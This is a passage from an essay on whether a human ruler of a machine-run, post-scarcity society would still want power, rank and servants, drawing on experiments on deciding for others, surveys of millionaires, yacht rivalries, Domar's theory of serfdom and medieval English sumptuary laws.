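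Gomez-Martinez and Herz could find two such options for 1,514 people. Of these, 41.4% would pay to choose, 18.8% would turn down a bonus to avoid choosing, and 39.8% would do neither. Those who would pay gave up an average of 8.2% of their own 2,000 points, or about 14p.

The method depends on people liking both options equally. Someone with a slight preference might pay to make sure the strangers get the better one. But most people made perfectly consistent choices in the first stage, and they were willing to pay only slightly less on average. A bigger limitation is that someone who would give up 10 points, less than a penny, counts as wanting power. In the experiment by Pikulina and Tergiman, the lowest positive price was 25 cents, which may be one reason they found a smaller share.

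### Would complete autonomy be enough?

Other research suggests that most of the appeal of power comes from autonomy. In nine studies across Europe, India and the United States, psychologists distinguished between experiencing power as influence over others and experiencing it as freedom from others' influence. Of the two, only the experience of power as freedom predicted how much people wanted it, and only gaining autonomy satisfied that desire. The Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control* describes related work by Ena Inesi and colleagues, who found that people with plenty of choice in their own lives strove less for power over others.

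If this is right, most people who ruled a post-scarcity society should lose much of their desire for power, because nobody would give them orders and machines would do whatever they wanted done. Such a ruler might happily leave other people alone, unless they seemed to threaten the ruler's autonomy.

However, autonomy alone doesn't seem to explain why people gave up some of their own earnings to set a stranger's pay, since their own earnings were already safe from other people's decisions. Gomez-Martinez and Herz also found that people who would pay to choose scored higher on a questionnaire about power motives, but not significantly higher on one about wanting control over their own lives. This suggests that the desire to decide for others is at least partly separate from the desire for independence.

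Both sets of findings could be correct. People may seek powerful jobs mainly for the freedom they offer, while a minority also enjoy deciding for others. Averages could hide that minority, because other people dislike having influence and would give up money to avoid it.

Abundance could also make rulers more likely to belong to this minority. Today, people who want autonomy have a good reason to compete for high positions, because bosses usually have more freedom than their staff. If machines gave everyone a comfortable income, those people could get that freedom by not working. A larger share of the people still competing for high office would then want influence over others, for good or bad reasons. This reasoning would not apply to someone who had taken power before the abundance arrived.

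### Who enjoys deciding for others?

Psychologists measure social dominance orientation, a general preference for hierarchy and for dominance over lower-status groups, with a questionnaire that Felicia Pratto, Jim Sidanius and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Someone can score high without wanting to command anybody personally, for instance by believing that some groups belong at the bottom of society. A person who loves making decisions for others may not want any group to rank below another.

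Gomez-Martinez and Herz found that people who would pay more to choose for strangers had somewhat higher social dominance orientation. They also gave less weight to equality when dividing money, and had more favourable views of army rule and of strong leaders who do not bother with parliament or elections. These associations remained after controlling for personality, age, income and education, but they were weak, so many people who like power also support equality and democracy.

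It is also hard to tell in advance who would use power kindly. Gidseg tested whether personality, politics, religiosity or authoritarian attitudes predicted how students treated their partners, and found that none did so reliably. A taste for influence also doesn't predict how someone will try to get it. A person who likes shaping other people's lives may be content to do so through prestige, for example as an admired teacher.

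### How common is the desire?

The experiments suggest that roughly 30% to 40% of people value power over others for itself, at least when it costs them very little. The true share could be well outside that range, because the lower figure comes from 178 students at one American university and the higher one includes people who would pay almost nothing for such power. The share who would give up a large part of their income for it is presumably much smaller, but a post-scarcity ruler would not have to make that sacrifice.

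These figures also cover only control over a stranger's money. The strangers in the experiments only received payments, so nobody had to obey an order or ask for permission. Someone who enjoys setting a stranger's pay might feel awful about making the stranger kneel, and someone who finds the pay game dull might love giving orders. The experiments therefore don't show how many people would enjoy forcing someone to obey, which is the kind of control most likely to make a ruler's subjects miserable.

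A ruler who likes deciding for others could have a reason to keep people dependent, even if the ruler is generous. Suppose machines can build a good house for every family. If every family has a right to one, the ruler doesn't get to decide who receives a house. A ruler who enjoys granting houses would want families to have to ask, even if the ruler nearly always said yes.

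## Do the very rich stop competing once their needs are met?

Billionaires own more than they could use in a lifetime, so they are the closest we have to people whose material needs are fully met. Unlike a post-scarcity ruler, however, they still need employees and customers, they can lose their fortunes, and more money still brings them things like control of a company or influence over an election. A billionaire who keeps accumulating may want those things and not care about rank. But if many billionaires lost interest in getting further ahead despite these incentives, we would have good reason to think that abundance weakens the desire for rank.

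Billionaires seldom answer questionnaires, so most research on the rich is about people with a few million dollars or just a good income.

### Do people with more money want more of it?

In *The More You Have, the More You Want?*, Wang, Jetten and Steffens (2020) asked over 1,000 Americans how far they agreed with statements such as "I would like to be wealthy". People with higher incomes and social class agreed more strongly than those with lower ones. Answers from more than 150,000 people in 78 countries and regions showed the same pattern.

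Ambitious people may simply earn more, so Wang and colleagues also ran experiments in which people imagined starting a new life in an invented society called Bimboola. The researchers randomly assigned them to a wealthy group, who chose among mansions, sports cars and luxury skiing holidays, or a poorer group, whose holiday options included half a day of window-shopping. The wealthy group then reported a stronger desire for wealth. They also agreed more strongly that wealth defined who they were, which may be why they wanted more. According to the University of Queensland (2019), where the team worked, wealthy people also felt their identity was more threatened when they risked losing their wealth.

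However, imagining wealth for a few minutes is a poor substitute for being rich for decades. People who have just been choosing a mansion are probably still thinking about mansions, and that may fade with time.

In a follow-up, *Restless in an Unequal World* (2023), Wang and colleagues separated the desire for "more than I have" from the desire for "more than other people", which is a positional preference. Participants again imagined their position, this time as members of the richest or poorest group in a very equal or very unequal country. Inequality strengthened the first desire more among the poor and the second more among the rich. If real wealth has the same effect as imagined wealth, a ruler at the top of an extremely unequal society would be especially keen to stay ahead of others.

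### What millionaires say they need

*The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) draws on two surveys of millionaires, each covering about 2,000 people in 17 countries. In the second survey, respondents rated their happiness from 1 to 10, and those below 10 said how much more wealth they would need to move up one point. Those who named an increase and had rated themselves below 9 then said how much they would need to reach 10.

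| Net worth | Average happiness | Share who said no increase would add a point | Share who said they would need ten times their wealth for a perfect 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1–1.9 million | 7.81 | 35.8% | 27.3% |
| $2–4.9 million | 7.87 | 36.9% | 27.3% |
| $5–9.9 million | 7.72 | 37.7% | 31.7% |
| $10 million or more | 8.03 | 40.4% | 17.1% |

Richer millionaires gave much the same answers as poorer ones, and the small differences in the last two columns could easily be due to chance. About three quarters of those who answered the last question thought they would need at least twice their current wealth. The amount people think they need therefore grows as they get richer, since someone with $10 million must gain ten times as much to double their wealth as someone with $1 million.

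Some millionaires do seem to be satisfied with what they have. Fewer than half answered that last question, and roughly 45% of the whole sample either rated their happiness at 10 already or said that no increase in wealth would make them a point happier. Some in the second group may have meant that no realistic increase would be large enough, but others presumably had all the money they wanted.

Those who expected more wealth to make them happier may have been partly right. *Money and Happiness: Extended Evidence Against Satiation* (Killingsworth, 2024) compared 33,269 American adults with two wealthy groups. The first was the 2,129 millionaires in the first survey used by Donnelly and colleagues. The second was 49 of 100 people contacted from the Forbes list of the wealthiest Americans, who had replied to a survey for *Happiness of the Very Wealthy* (Diener, Horwitz and Emmons, 1985). The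 wealthy were substantially happier than people earning over $500,000 a year. According to Knowledge at Wharton, their life satisfaction averaged close to 6 on a seven-point scale, compared with just above 4 for people on low incomes.

That gap is too large to dismiss, but its size is uncertain because the groups differ in more than wealth. For example, most of the millionaires lived outside the United States, and their satisfaction varied a lot by country. Among the millionaires, extra wealth made little difference. Those worth $1.5–2.9 million averaged 5.79, and those worth over $15 million averaged 5.84.

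If wealth makes the rich happier, it may be for reasons other than rank. In an interview with Nautilus (2023), Killingsworth attributed about three quarters of the link between income and happiness to people's sense of control over their own lives. Machines could give everyone that kind of control without anyone having to outrank others.

### How much would be enough?

For *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* (2022), psychologists Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno asked 7,860 people to imagine their absolutely ideal life and then choose one of eight imaginary lotteries. The prizes ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world. Every lottery offered the same chance of winning, so people had no reason to choose a smaller prize unless they preferred it.

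Bain (2022) reports in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* that most people in 86% of the countries chose $10 million or less, and that most in India and Russia chose $1 million or less. Fewer than a quarter of all participants chose $100 billion. The share was 8% in China, 32% in the United States and 39% in Indonesia, according to *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth* (Reynolds, 2022). People tended to want either a comfortable fortune or as much as they could get, and few chose $1 billion.

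In their answers, more than three quarters of people passed up the prize that would have made them the richest person in the world, though they could have had it for free. Some may have feared the attention, or thought it wrong for one person to own so much. Others may want to be first at something other than money. Still others may only want to be richer than everyone they know, and $10 million would be enough for most people to achieve that.

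Bain and Bongiorno asked people how much wealth they wanted and found that the answers did not vary meaningfully with socioeconomic status. Wang and colleagues asked how strongly people wanted wealth and found that better-off people wanted it more. Both findings can be true, because a comfortable lawyer could be keener on money than a cleaner and still have the same sum in mind. Neither team set out to study the very rich.

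In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno re-examined American surveys from 1975 to 1991. The economist Richard Easterlin had used parts of these surveys to argue that wants grow as fast as incomes, with people always wanting about two more items than they have from a list of ten that included a second car and a vacation home. Across all 11,865 respondents, however, people with higher incomes had fewer unmet wants. Bain notes in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that a substantial share had none. People can evidently get enough of the listed items, but those who have them may start wanting things that were not on the list, such as a yacht.

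### Whom do the rich compare themselves with?

Whether a rich person minds other people's gains depends on whom they compare themselves with. The philosopher Bertrand Russell observed that beggars envy more successful beggars, not millionaires. *The Local Ladder Effect* (Anderson, Kraus and colleagues, 2011) quotes this remark to support the claim that people care most about their standing among those they deal with face to face.

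In a study of 80 members of 12 student groups, such as sororities, students who had more respect within their group were happier, but those whose families were richer than other members' families were not. In an online experiment with 228 people, some participants compared themselves with people whom nobody in their own circles respected, and others with people whom everybody respected. The first group then felt better than the second. When the comparison was about money, education and jobs, participants felt no different whether they thought of people at the bottom or the top. The experiment gave no evidence that people enjoy being richer than the poor, though such a brief exercise can't rule it out.

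Renner, Giese and colleagues, in *Psychological well-being and social status in China and Germany*, likewise found that life satisfaction was more strongly related to standing among friends than to income and education. Nobody has repeated these studies with billionaires, but if billionaires are like everyone else, they mostly compare themselves with other billionaires.

Their yachts suggest that some of the very rich keep competing. In the early 2000s, the German shipyard Lürssen was building the 393-foot Rising Sun for Larry Ellison, the head of the software company Oracle. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A 150-Foot Yacht?*, Ellison ordered the builders to extend it to 452 feet when it became clear that the Octopus, owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, was 21 feet longer. An extra 22 feet would have made Ellison's yacht longer than Allen's, but he added 59. He may have wanted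 to beat Allen by a wide margin, or to stay ahead of the next rival.

Ellison later told Forbes, "I think I made a mistake, making Rising Sun so big", according to Power & Motoryacht's *#1*, which also reports that he was building a 250-footer. The rivalry had left him with a yacht that was less pleasant to use. He was then willing to replace it with one far smaller than the largest, so his desire to be ahead seems to have faded, at least in yachts.

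Yachts have kept growing. The longest, Azzam, reportedly built for members of Abu Dhabi's royal family, grew from a planned 145 metres to 180, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Top-10 Largest Yachts in the World, 2025*. The shipyard attributes the change to "optimisation", so we can't be sure that rivalry was the reason. The fourth-longest yacht in Boat International's *The top 25 largest yachts in the world* is 158 metres, about 20 metres longer than Rising Sun. Google co-founder Sergey Brin sailed the 466-foot Dragonfly, rumoured to be worth $450 million, into Miami for an art fair (Fortune, 2026). Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's Koru reportedly cost $500 million. It is only 417 feet long, but a 2025 Fortune article calls it the world's largest sailing yacht, a separate category that allows two owners to each have the largest yacht of a kind.

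### What ordinary people's gains would mean to a billionaire

None of these owners lost status when someone with far less money bought a bigger fishing boat. If billionaires compete only with each other, everyone else could become many times richer without threatening their rank. Billionaires would then have no positional reason to prevent this, but also none to help. Ellison's contest with Allen, for example, gave neither man a reason to care whether other people had boats at all.

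Abundance could turn ordinary people into rivals of the very rich. A billionaire can ignore a dentist because the dentist will never own a 450-foot yacht. But if machines could build one for every household, large yachts would no longer show rank, just as silk wouldn't if it were free. Some owners might then want to keep everyone else from having them.

Second, large yachts need harbour space, which is a positional good in Hirsch's sense. Fortune mentions a New York Times report that Koru was too big to dock with other private yachts in Florida. Even yacht owners who never compared themselves with anyone could object to millions of new yachts because they would crowd the harbours.

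A single ruler might also have no other billionaires to compete with. We can't infer from the local-ladder studies whom such a person would compare themselves with, since everyone in them had peers. The ruler might look to advisers, to famous rulers of the past, or to nobody. Ordinary subjects would matter more to a ruler who was used to having rivals and looked for new ones among them.

### Generosity that leaves the giver on top

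Many rich people give away a lot of money, but the evidence on whether wealth goes with generosity is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments by Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy (2015) as evidence that wealthy people are more likely to give money to those in need. In these experiments, Dutch millionaires gave more to a poorer person who had no power over the outcome than to one who could punish a mean offer. This is encouraging, because a ruler's subjects would have no such power either. However, Donnelly and colleagues also cite research in which people of higher social class behaved less charitably towards others.

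Generosity in these experiments also didn't change the millionaires' rank, because they remained far richer than the recipients whatever they gave. The same is true of large-scale philanthropy. Andrew Carnegie gave away most of his steel fortune and paid for more than two thousand public libraries. Their readers benefited greatly, but Carnegie was still very rich, and many of the buildings carried his name. Someone who gives away $90 billion of a $100 billion fortune still has a hundred thousand times as much as a family with $100,000.

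Such a donor does fall behind other billionaires, though, and loses rank that matters if billionaires compare themselves with each other. The loss may be easier to accept because giving brings prestige. Donors can compete over the size of their gifts as they do over the length of their yachts, and competing to build the best hospital does much more good for other people. A ruler who wanted this kind of prestige could be very generous. But philanthropy can't show whether the rich would accept other people becoming their equals, because no donor has ever been able to raise everyone to their level.

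People's stated plans are only a rough guide to how they would use great wealth. In the lottery study, those who chose $100 billion were more likely than others to say they would spend it on social problems, although most still planned to spend it on themselves. Bain found that when participants ranked their values, this group cared no more than the others about helping people, but cared more about power and success.

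### Were they competitive before they were rich?

The famous cases of very rich people who keep competing make wealth look worse at satisfying people than it is. Someone who enjoys beating rivals is more likely to build a huge company than someone who would happily stop working at 40. People who stop at $5 million never appear on a list of billionaires, and billionaires who live quietly get less press coverage.

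If competitive people tend to become rich, and wealth does little to change them, heirs should be less driven than people who made their own money. Some evidence fits this. Donnelly and colleagues cite studies in which people who received large inheritances became less likely to work. By contrast, Smeets, Whillans and colleagues found in *Time Use and Happiness of Millionaires* that wealthy Dutch people, many of whom presumably made their own money, spent as much time working as the general population.

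The millionaires' answers about how much more wealth they needed fit it less well. Donnelly and colleagues recorded what share of each person's sources of wealth were unearned, meaning inheritance or marriage. This share barely correlated with the increase in wealth that people thought would make them happier. So people who were given their wealth apparently wanted about as large an increase as people who earned it. The measure is crude because it counts sources, not dollars. Someone who inherited $9 million and saved $1 million from a salary would count as having earned half their wealth.

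Age made more difference. Older millionaires said they needed smaller increases, and younger people in the lottery study were more likely to want the maximum. The desire for more may fade with age, but both surveys questioned people only once, so the generations may simply differ.

Because of this selection, the very rich are weak evidence about what abundance would do to an average person, but they may be good evidence about a ruler who had beaten many rivals to reach power. Such a ruler would probably be more like Ellison, who ordered another 59 feet of yacht, than like the typical person who chose the $10 million prize. An heir who took over the same position without competing for it could be quite different.

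## When machines make everything, does status come from commanding people?

If machines gave every household a superyacht, people who still wanted to show their rank would need something machines can't make. Vincenzo Alfano and Pietro Maffettone (2025) argue that these status seekers would want other people's time. Someone with unlimited free shirts would want one sewn by a person, so there would still be jobs even if production didn't need workers.

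That is good news for anyone worried about unemployment, but it is less reassuring if a ruler wants other people's time and can take it without their consent.

### A machine that makes anything for free

Alfano and Maffettone imagine an "all you can want machine" that produces any good, and most services, for free. In the first phase, only some people have access to one, and the most popular goods become free first. Human work gets more expensive, for a reason the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. A haircut takes about as long as it always has, but barbers' pay has to keep up with pay in industries where machines have raised output, so haircuts keep getting more expensive relative to factory goods. Alfano and Maffettone accept that employers might want fewer workers during this phase.

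In the second phase everyone has a machine, perhaps because the machines can copy themselves or a kind government hands them out. The price of everything they make falls to zero. Alfano and Maffettone's example is a pair of Prada trainers that costs €870 and differs from much cheaper shoes only in its visible logo. Once anyone can have an identical pair for free, the trainers no longer show anything about the person wearing them.

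Alfano and Maffettone argue that people would still want status however rich everyone became. Nobody can buy status directly, so people spend money on things that others will notice. Once goods are free, they stop working as signals, and people who want to stand out have to find something that is still scarce. Time stays scarce because everyone has only 24 hours in a day, and an hour a tailor spends sewing one customer's shirt can't go to another customer. A hand-sewn shirt therefore shows that its owner got somebody to give up part of a day.

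Machines can make furniture and clothes more cheaply than craftsmen can, and handmade versions have already become luxuries. Small flaws add to their value because they show that a person did the work. The shirtmaker Charles Tyrwhitt sells embroidered initials for shirts that are not handmade, and Alfano and Maffettone interpret this as an attempt to make the shirts look handmade.

Other scarce goods would compete with human time as sources of status. Alfano and Maffettone mention Van Gogh's paintings, whose number will never grow. The best land would also stay scarce, a point Harrod made about what he called oligarchic wealth. But everybody has some time to trade, whereas very few people can own a Van Gogh.

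It is harder to see what the tailor would accept as payment, since he has a machine too. Alfano and Maffettone answer that people would pay for each other's time mostly with their own. The tailor might sew for a musician who plays at weddings, and they would use money to avoid having to find an exact swap. This limits how much service anyone could buy. If everyone's hours were worth the same, a person could afford one full-time servant only by working full-time for others. Some people's hours would be worth far more, so a popular singer might employ several tailors. But most people could afford a few handmade things, not a staff of servants.

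### Longer lives and copied people

Alfano and Maffettone also ask what would happen if the machine could extend life indefinitely. They discuss a story by Jorge Luis Borges about a city of immortals, one of whom has stopped moving because he has no reason to do now what he could do later. They reply that people who might live forever could still have accidents, and the things they want could disappear. Venice, for example, might sink before an immortal visits it. People would therefore still prefer to have things sooner, and time would keep its value. Time would also keep its value because even an immortal tailor has only 24 hours today, and customers who want a shirt for tomorrow's party have to compete for them.

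Copying people would be a bigger problem. If the machine could produce any number of human beings, human time would be unlimited at every moment, and Alfano and Maffettone concede that it could then no longer signal status. They may be conceding too much, because copying would make service plentiful only if the copies did as they were told. A copied tailor would also have a machine and be free to spend his day as he pleased, so he would need a reason to sew, just as the original did.

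### Spending on the human touch

*What will be scarce?* (2026), by Alex Imas, reaches a similar conclusion about jobs through a more conventional economic argument. Imas is one of the two economists behind the experiments in which people paid more for a T-shirt when others were barred from buying one. He begins with Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making and then decided this had been a mistake. The company found that ceramic cups, good seats and handwritten notes made customers stay longer, and it is now hiring more baristas per shop.

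Imas expects the wider economy to follow the same pattern as farming. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do today, though Americans eat at least as much. People can eat only so much, so as they got richer they spent the extra money on other things. Economists call this an income effect, and Imas cites an estimate that income effects explain over three quarters of such shifts between industries. If that holds for AI, future jobs will depend mainly on what people want more of when they are rich.

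He thinks they will want more from what he calls the relational sector, where a person's involvement is part of what the customer pays for. It includes nurses, teachers, therapists, tailors and live performers. American spending already fits this pattern. In 2022, the richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, but the gap was much wider for restaurants, entertainment and education.

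To show why human work might keep its value, Imas describes an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel. People bid on art prints after learning how much AI was involved in making them and whether there was one copy or many. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made art but only 21% to the value of AI-generated art. Imas attributes the gap to people thinking that AI could always make again anything it has made. In a June 2026 debate with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the experiment compared a single copy with 500 copies, and that the number made "no difference" for AI prints. This doesn't match the 21%, unless he meant that the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. In both accounts, human-made prints gained more from being exclusive.

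However, machine-made things can have some exclusivity. In November 2024 a portrait of the mathematician Alan Turing by a robot called Ai-Da sold at auction for $1.08 million, according to Columbia Business School. The school also describes research in which a "human-made" label raised the perceived value of art only when people saw it beside art labelled as AI-made. This finding is only a limited problem for Imas, because people in an automated economy would see machine-made things all the time.

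Imas claims only that work with a human element will remain a substantial part of the economy, at least in rich countries. He thinks workers' share of national income may well shrink, and he expects land, energy and computing power to absorb a lot of money too. In the debate he said that economists have hardly any data on how much customers would pay to keep a person involved. He also said that much of his argument would change if people could live forever. Rich families usually spend or give away their fortunes after the founder dies, but an owner who never died could keep reinvesting and never spend much on other people.

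Most relational work also has little to do with rank. Patients don't feel superior to their nurses, and the winning bidder for a print doesn't get to tell the artist what to do. Even if Imas is completely right about jobs, we can't conclude from his evidence that people want servants, only that they value human involvement and exclusive things.

### Does it matter how large this sector gets?

Philip Trammell, the economist who wrote Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), disagrees with Imas about the long run. He starts by showing how a mild taste for human work could keep it valuable. Suppose a person's satisfaction depends on machine-made goods, *K*, and human work, *L*, as follows:

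*u* = 10(1 − *e*⁻ᴷ) + (1 − *e*⁻ᴸ).

Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and people at most 1, so this person could live very well without any human work. But machines multiply while the number of people stays the same, and each extra machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the one before. Prices reflect how much satisfaction the last unit of each good or service adds. With *L* fixed at 1, human work's share of spending therefore rises from about 9% when *K* is 1 to 52% when *K* is 5 and 99% when *K* is 10.

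Trammell nevertheless expects people to keep spending most of their money on machine-made goods, because automation will keep producing new things they want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have argued that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend nearly everything on singers. Today singers get almost none of our money, because we spend it on newer goods such as cars and smartphones. Imas replies that people chose cheap factory goods over artisans' work when most households were short of money, and that richer households may choose differently.

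This disagreement is important for anyone who hopes to earn a living, but it matters much less for how a ruler would behave. Ten thousand palace servants would barely affect the national accounts of a large country, so they could spend their lives serving a ruler even if Trammell is right that human work will shrink to almost nothing as a share of the economy.

### From hiring a servant to commanding one

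Someone who buys a hand-sewn shirt gets a few hours of a tailor's work but no control over the rest of the tailor's day. A person who wants to show rank by commanding people wants something more like a footman, who stands by the door all evening in case a guest arrives. A machine could open the door just as well, but it wouldn't show guests that the employer has a human being at his disposal.

Today a footman does this for wages. In a talk quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, a post for an online reading group, the economist Tyler Cowen predicted that people who work well with smart machines will become extremely wealthy and employ "personal servants", who will also earn a fair amount. This arrangement works as long as the servants need to earn. Once every household has Alfano and Maffettone's machine, employers can't attract a footman by offering him goods, because he already has them.

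Anyone who still wanted a footman would have to offer him something scarce, such as a house by the sea, make sure he went without things the machines could easily supply, or threaten him. The first is hired service and the last is compelled service. They differ in what happens to a servant who says no, since a hired servant in a rich society goes home to a comfortable life, while a compelled one is punished.

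Letting people go hungry until they agree to serve is compulsion, even if nobody mentions a punishment. It can look like hiring, because the servants sign contracts and can leave whenever they like. Employers in poor countries today may also rely on workers who have few other choices, but most of these employers did not cause the poverty and could not end it. A ruler whose machines could easily feed everyone would be causing the poverty by withholding the food.

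Hired servants would also be choosy. Alfano and Maffettone compare their machine to a generous welfare state, which lets workers turn down bad jobs and hold out for good ones. A footman with a machine at home might happily open doors but would quit if his employer told him to crawl. A ruler who wanted people to obey every order therefore could not rely on hiring them, even by offering them seaside houses.

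### Free land and unfree peasants

Russian landowners once had a similar problem, because the workers they needed could live well without them. *The Causes of Slavery*, by the economist Evsey Domar (1969, published in a journal in 1970), tries to explain why Russian peasants were free in 1550 but a century later were serfs, who had to work for a landowner and could not leave.

Domar took the story from the historian Kliuchevsky. Moscow was fighting long wars and needed more soldiers than its taxes could pay for, so it gave them land to live off. But land was worth little without people to farm it, and Russia's conquests along the Volga had opened up better soil for peasants to move to. The soldiers had to compete for the remaining peasants with great nobles and the Church, who could offer more. Under pressure from the soldiers, the government gradually took away the peasants' right to move.

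Suppose good land is free and a family can grow 100 sacks of grain a year on it. No family will work for a landowner for less than 100 sacks, but that is all its work produces, so the landowner has nothing left. Even if landowners own all the land, they will outbid each other for workers until pay is close to 100 sacks again, as long as peasants can move. If the government forbids peasants to leave, the bidding stops. A landowner can then let each family keep 50 sacks, enough to survive, and take the other 50. In Russia, serfs managed to feed themselves while working half their time or more for their masters.

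Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can never all exist together, though any two of them can. The American North had free land and free farmers, so few people there could live off an estate. Russia had free land and a landowning class, and its peasants lost their freedom. In Western Europe around 1300, population growth had made land scarce, so landowners could live on rents without binding peasants to the land, and serfdom declined. Domar thought economics alone could not predict which of the three would be missing, because that depended on the government, by which he meant anyone able to keep order and use force.

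England after the Black Death doesn't fit Domar's idea well. The plague made workers scarce and land plentiful, yet serfdom did not return. Domar admitted that he had no good economic explanation and suggested that the landowners were divided, since those who had lost the most peasants wanted other landowners' peasants to be free to move. Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018) summarizes views less sympathetic to Domar. Several historians and economists have argued that the shortage of workers itself weakened serfdom, because peasants could now find vacant farms or jobs in town workshops. The historian Robert Brenner denied that the balance of land and labour had any effect on serfdom. *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism*, by the economist Jonathan Conning, later turned Domar's idea into a formal model in which initial land ownership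 also matters. So when people can live well without a master, would-be masters have a reason to use force, but they may be unable or unwilling to.

### How far does the comparison hold?

If everyone had free machines, servants could live well without a master, as peasants could when land was free. A class of people with many servants could then exist only if they offered those servants something machines can't make, or if other people lost their machines or their freedom.

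Forcing people to serve by taking away the machines would be easier than it was by taking away the land. Russian landowners competed with each other, so even though they owned all the land, they needed a law to stop peasants from leaving. A single ruler who controlled every machine would have no competitors, and could let people go wherever they liked but refuse them food and housing until they agreed to serve. Escape would also be harder. Russian serfs often ran away, and Domar notes that fear of this could restrain their masters, but a ruler with obedient machines could watch every road.

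The comparison fails because the motives differ. Russian soldiers got their income from peasants, and without that income the state would have had no army. A post-scarcity ruler gets both food and soldiers from machines, so the ruler has no economic reason to make anyone work and would do so only to enjoy being served or for some political purpose. Far fewer people could also be affected, because a ruler who wants a splendid court might be satisfied with a few hundred people, whereas every extra serf brought a landowner more grain.

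That taste may also have existed in Domar's Russia. He points out that in early nineteenth-century novels, a landowner's social position depends less on his land than on how many "souls", or registered male peasants, he owns. In Pushkin's *Dubrovsky*, one landowner has seventy souls and a prince has three thousand. Since serfs still produced an income, readers may have taken the number as just a measure of wealth, like a salary today. But Domar also thinks that owners may keep slaves for social prestige after slavery stops being profitable, though he says this only in a note and offers no evidence.

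### Would enough people volunteer?

A ruler might not have to compel anyone, because people do a lot for esteem. Henrich and Gil-White observed that people offer flattery and small services to be near someone they admire. A ruler could also reward people with titles and medals, which cost nothing to make. Alfano and Maffettone add that some workers would find purpose in satisfying other people's wants, including the desire for status.

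Some people might also serve in a palace for the company. Bosworth and Snower (2021), in *Technological Advance, Social Fragmentation and Welfare*, argue that technology can hardly reduce the time that friendship and care take, but it makes goods for showing off ever cheaper. In their model, people respond to growing wealth by narrowing their social circles and competing more for status. If they are right, people in a very rich society could be lonely.

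But even a ruler who spent 16 hours a day talking to a thousand attendants could give each of them less than a minute of company a day. The attendants could keep each other company, but they could do that without a ruler. Bosworth and Snower also cite evidence that people compare themselves less with those they are close to. A ruler might therefore feel less superior to an attendant who became a friend than to one who remained a stranger.

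Even so, a ruler should easily find a thousand volunteers to staff a palace, since in a country of 50 million people that is only one person in 50,000. Getting everybody to serve would be harder, because some people will refuse whatever the honour, and a medal that every citizen has impresses nobody. The ruler would have to keep people needy or threaten them.

### Lifelike servants and new fashions

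Machines might make human servants seem like a nuisance. The Forethought essay argues that once robots can do everything better, using a person means giving up something better, even if the person works for free. A hike with a human guide, for example, uses energy the hiker could have spent on a safer, more beautiful hike planned by machines. A ruler who cared about comfort, or who was happy with artificial admirers, would choose the machines.

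A ruler who wanted to display rank might still prefer human servants, because anyone could have a robot footman. But if robots looked exactly like people, a human footman would impress guests only if someone vouched that he was human, and Imas expects there to be jobs for "provenance certifiers". Rulers who enjoy control for its own sake might want people to command even with no guests to impress. Pikulina and Tergiman's experiments suggest that such people want control over a person and not just over an outcome, but nobody has tested whether a convincing robot would satisfy them.

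The signs of rank also change. Veblen described aristocrats displaying their standing through leisure, and the urban rich who came later displaying theirs through consumption. Trammell expects that the rich will compete mainly through what they own. They already buy sports teams, racehorses and newspapers that make less money than other investments would, and he thinks status was surely part of why Elon Musk bought Twitter. The purest version is a contest for first place on the list of the wealthiest people, which requires no servants. Trammell also thinks that people who compete this way will end up with most of the wealth, because their fortunes keep growing while others spend theirs on monuments and entourages.

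That last argument depends on many owners competing for a long time. A ruler who controlled all the machines would not fall behind anybody by keeping a large court. Fashions can also outlive the conditions that produced them. Domar thinks Russians went on ranking landowners by how many "souls", or serfs, they owned long after workers had probably stopped being scarce. A ruler who grew up in today's economy, where important people have staff, might go on wanting staff even when there was nothing left for them to do.

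## Have elites held others down only to stay above them?

Russian landowners lived off their serfs, so we can't tell from serfdom alone whether they also liked having people beneath them. Better evidence would be cases where those on top restricted other people and gained nothing material by it, or even lost something. These are hard to find because rulers have nearly always had two other motives for oppressing people, which are extraction (taking their work or property) and security against revolt. Abundance would make extraction pointless, and a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have less need for security. The useful cases are therefore restrictions that a ruler who cared only about wealth and safety would not have imposed.

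Sumptuary laws look promising, because a duke is no poorer when a weaver wears silk.

### What a ploughman could wear

The Black Death reached England in 1348 and made workers scarce. In the 1360s and 1370s, a farm labourer's wages bought about 59% more wheat than at the start of the century, according to figures reprinted by the Ames Foundation. Parliament had already capped wages in 1351, which saved employers money. In 1363 it also limited what people could wear and eat, though this saved employers much less, if anything.

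| Who | Most expensive cloth allowed | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Ploughmen, shepherds and anyone with goods worth less than 40s | Blanket cloth and russet wool at 12d | Linen belts, and no excessive eating or drinking |
| Servants of lords and craftsmen | 26s 8d for a whole cloth | No gold, silver or silk, and meat or fish only once a day |
| Craftsmen and yeomen | 40s | No silk, silver or jewels, and no fur except lamb, rabbit, cat and fox |
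| Gentlemen below the rank of knight, with land worth less than £100 a year | 60s | No gold, silver, silk or jewels |
| Squires with land worth at least £133 a year | 66s 8d | Silk and silver allowed |
| Poorer knights | 80s | No cloth of gold or ermine |
| Knights with land worth more than £267 a year | No limit | No ermine, and jewels only on the head |

Merchants with goods worth £500 could dress like gentlemen with £100 a year from land, so the law did not simply favour birth over money. The limits also applied to wives and children. Parliament told clothmakers to produce enough cloth at each permitted price, so that nobody could use a shortage as an excuse. People who wore forbidden clothes forfeited them to the king.

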